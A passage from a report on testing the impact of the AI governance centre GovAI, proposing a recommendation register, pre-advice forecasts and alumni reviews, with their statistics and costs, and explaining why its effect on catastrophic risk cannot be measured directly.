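A full register of GovAI's recommendations would correct the bias towards successes if GovAI recorded each one on the day it was made. Each entry would list the officials who received the recommendation, the exact change GovAI wanted and a deadline. An outsider would keep a copy so that nobody could alter the entries later.

The evaluator would then pick entries at random. Most of the rejected ones would need only a quick check that officials had not adopted part of the idea, and she could spend her time tracing the rest. Suppose she picks 30 recommendations and finds none that changed a decision. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, this would happen only about 4% of the time:

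0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

A funder who had assumed 10% should then choose a much lower figure. One who had assumed 1% would have little reason to change it, because 30 failures in a row are likely at that success rate.

The register would be cheap, but GovAI could spoil it by entering dozens of safe recommendations that officials were about to adopt anyway. Entries on private advice may have to stay sealed for a couple of years, because officials might stop asking for it if they thought their questions would become public. An evaluator could still count those entries, and GovAI could publish the totals without the details.

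### Forecasts recorded before the advice

People who already know the outcome find it hard to judge what would have happened without GovAI. Forecasts made before GovAI intervenes avoid this problem. Suppose GovAI plans to promote 20 proposals in the coming year. Outside forecasters would estimate how likely governments or developers are to adopt each one by a set date, without knowing which proposals GovAI will support.

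If the forecasts for the 20 proposals average 25%, we would expect officials to adopt about five. If the forecasts were right and the decisions independent, officials would adopt nine or more only about 4% of the time, so nine adoptions would be decent evidence that GovAI made a difference. If officials adopt only five, GovAI has no visible effect, and a funder should lower its estimate of GovAI's impact, though not to zero, because 20 proposals are too few to reveal an effect of a few percentage points.

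Forecasters could be bad at this kind of prediction. Researchers who predicted how American cities would use the results of their own experiments badly underestimated how much it mattered whether a city was already sending a letter. The forecasters should therefore also assess 20 similar proposals that GovAI doesn't intend to support. If they are too pessimistic about those as well, the evaluator can correct for that bias.

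Staff could make their own forecasts before each project, such as a 30% chance that a developer will change a particular clause. The usual score for such a forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the change happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Staff who repeatedly say 30% and succeed 3% of the time are overestimating their influence, and a funder should discount their other estimates too. Staff would have to give forecasts about confidential talks to an outsider, who would keep them sealed until the decision.

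A bolder centre could list all the proposals it has ready and randomly choose half to promote first. This would in principle be the best test of policy advice, but no centre has enough proposals to run it. Detecting a rise in the adoption rate from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 in each half. GovAI would also have to hold back some of its best ideas while it thinks the decisions are urgent.

### Reviewing what alumni decided

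A fellow who gets a good job may still change nothing there. To check whether one did, independent reviewers could sample alumni a few years after the fellowship, identify two or three decisions each took part in, and ask what that person contributed. They would read whatever documents the employer allowed and talk to the person's manager and to a colleague who had disagreed with the former fellow. For comparison, they should examine decisions by people in similar jobs who had never been to GovAI, and they should rate the work without knowing who had been a fellow.

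Choosing the sample is difficult because a few people may have most of the influence. If five of 100 alumni account for nearly all of it, a random sample of 20 has about a 32% chance of missing all five. The reviewers should therefore include everyone in a senior post and a random sample of the others. They should also look for harm and count it against the programme, for example if an alumnus helped a developer release a dangerous model sooner or helped a government adopt a bad rule.

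Official secrecy and company contracts will prevent the reviewers from examining many of the most important decisions, so their results will mostly describe alumni with less sensitive jobs. The reviewers' own opinions will also affect their findings, since a reviewer who favours strict regulation will credit an official who argued for it with good judgement. At least one reviewer should therefore be an informed sceptic.

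A funder should lower its estimate if the alumni's contributions look no better than those of their colleagues, or if most managers say the decision would have been the same with someone else in the job. The calculation gave each additional person a 0.125% chance per year of changing a major decision. A review of 40 people could not confirm such a small figure, but it could show whether they are ever in a position to change a major decision.

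### What the tests would cost

These rough estimates assume that an evaluator costs $10,000 a month, including overheads. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests that the fellowship figure is realistic, since one person went through 647 profiles by hand.

| Test | Work involved | Cost | Time until a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows against near misses | 770 public profiles at 25 minutes each | $20,000 | Months, if past applicants can be included |
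| Register and process tracing | 30 recommendations, about eight of which need a month each, plus a month to set up | $90,000 | One to three years |
| Forecasts | 40 proposals, 15 paid forecasters | $25,000 | One to two years |
| Review of alumni | 20 people at a week each | $50,000 | Under a year |

Together the tests would cost $185,000, less than 2% of what GovAI spent in 2025. The near-miss comparison should come first because it is cheap, uses existing data and tests a number that half of the estimated impact depends on. The register should start at the same time, since nobody can reconstruct an unbiased one years later.

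### Why nobody can test the last link directly

No test can show that GovAI has made a catastrophe less likely, because we can observe only one world, where the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Even if we could observe many copies of the world, we would need a total of about 150,000 years from copies with the rule and another 150,000 from copies without it to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.9% with the reliability used above.

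Evaluators of less dramatic programmes have also chosen not to focus on the final link. Taylor writes that the funders of the large think tank programme decided not to make improvement in people's lives a central question, because they doubted anyone could measure it. They looked instead at the think tanks' research, organisation and engagement with policy.

For AI, an evaluator can at least measure whether developers behave differently after a rule takes effect. She could record how many models undergo outside tests before release, how long an escaped agent runs before anyone notices, and how often a company delays a launch because of a bad test result. Comparing companies that a law covers with similar companies that it doesn't would help separate the law's effect from other changes that year. If the covered companies only publish more documents, a funder should lower its estimates of the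 law's effect and of GovAI's impact through it.

Each of these measures can also suggest the opposite of the truth. Reported accidents may rise because AI has become more dangerous or because companies have become more honest. The commenter from MATS on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* warns that such short-term measures may be highly misleading, and notes that people in the field still seriously disagree about whether training models on human ratings was good or bad for safety. An evaluator who counted the safety techniques companies had adopted would have recorded that training as a success, while some safety researchers would have counted it as harmful.

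The size of the risk therefore has to come from arguments about AI itself.
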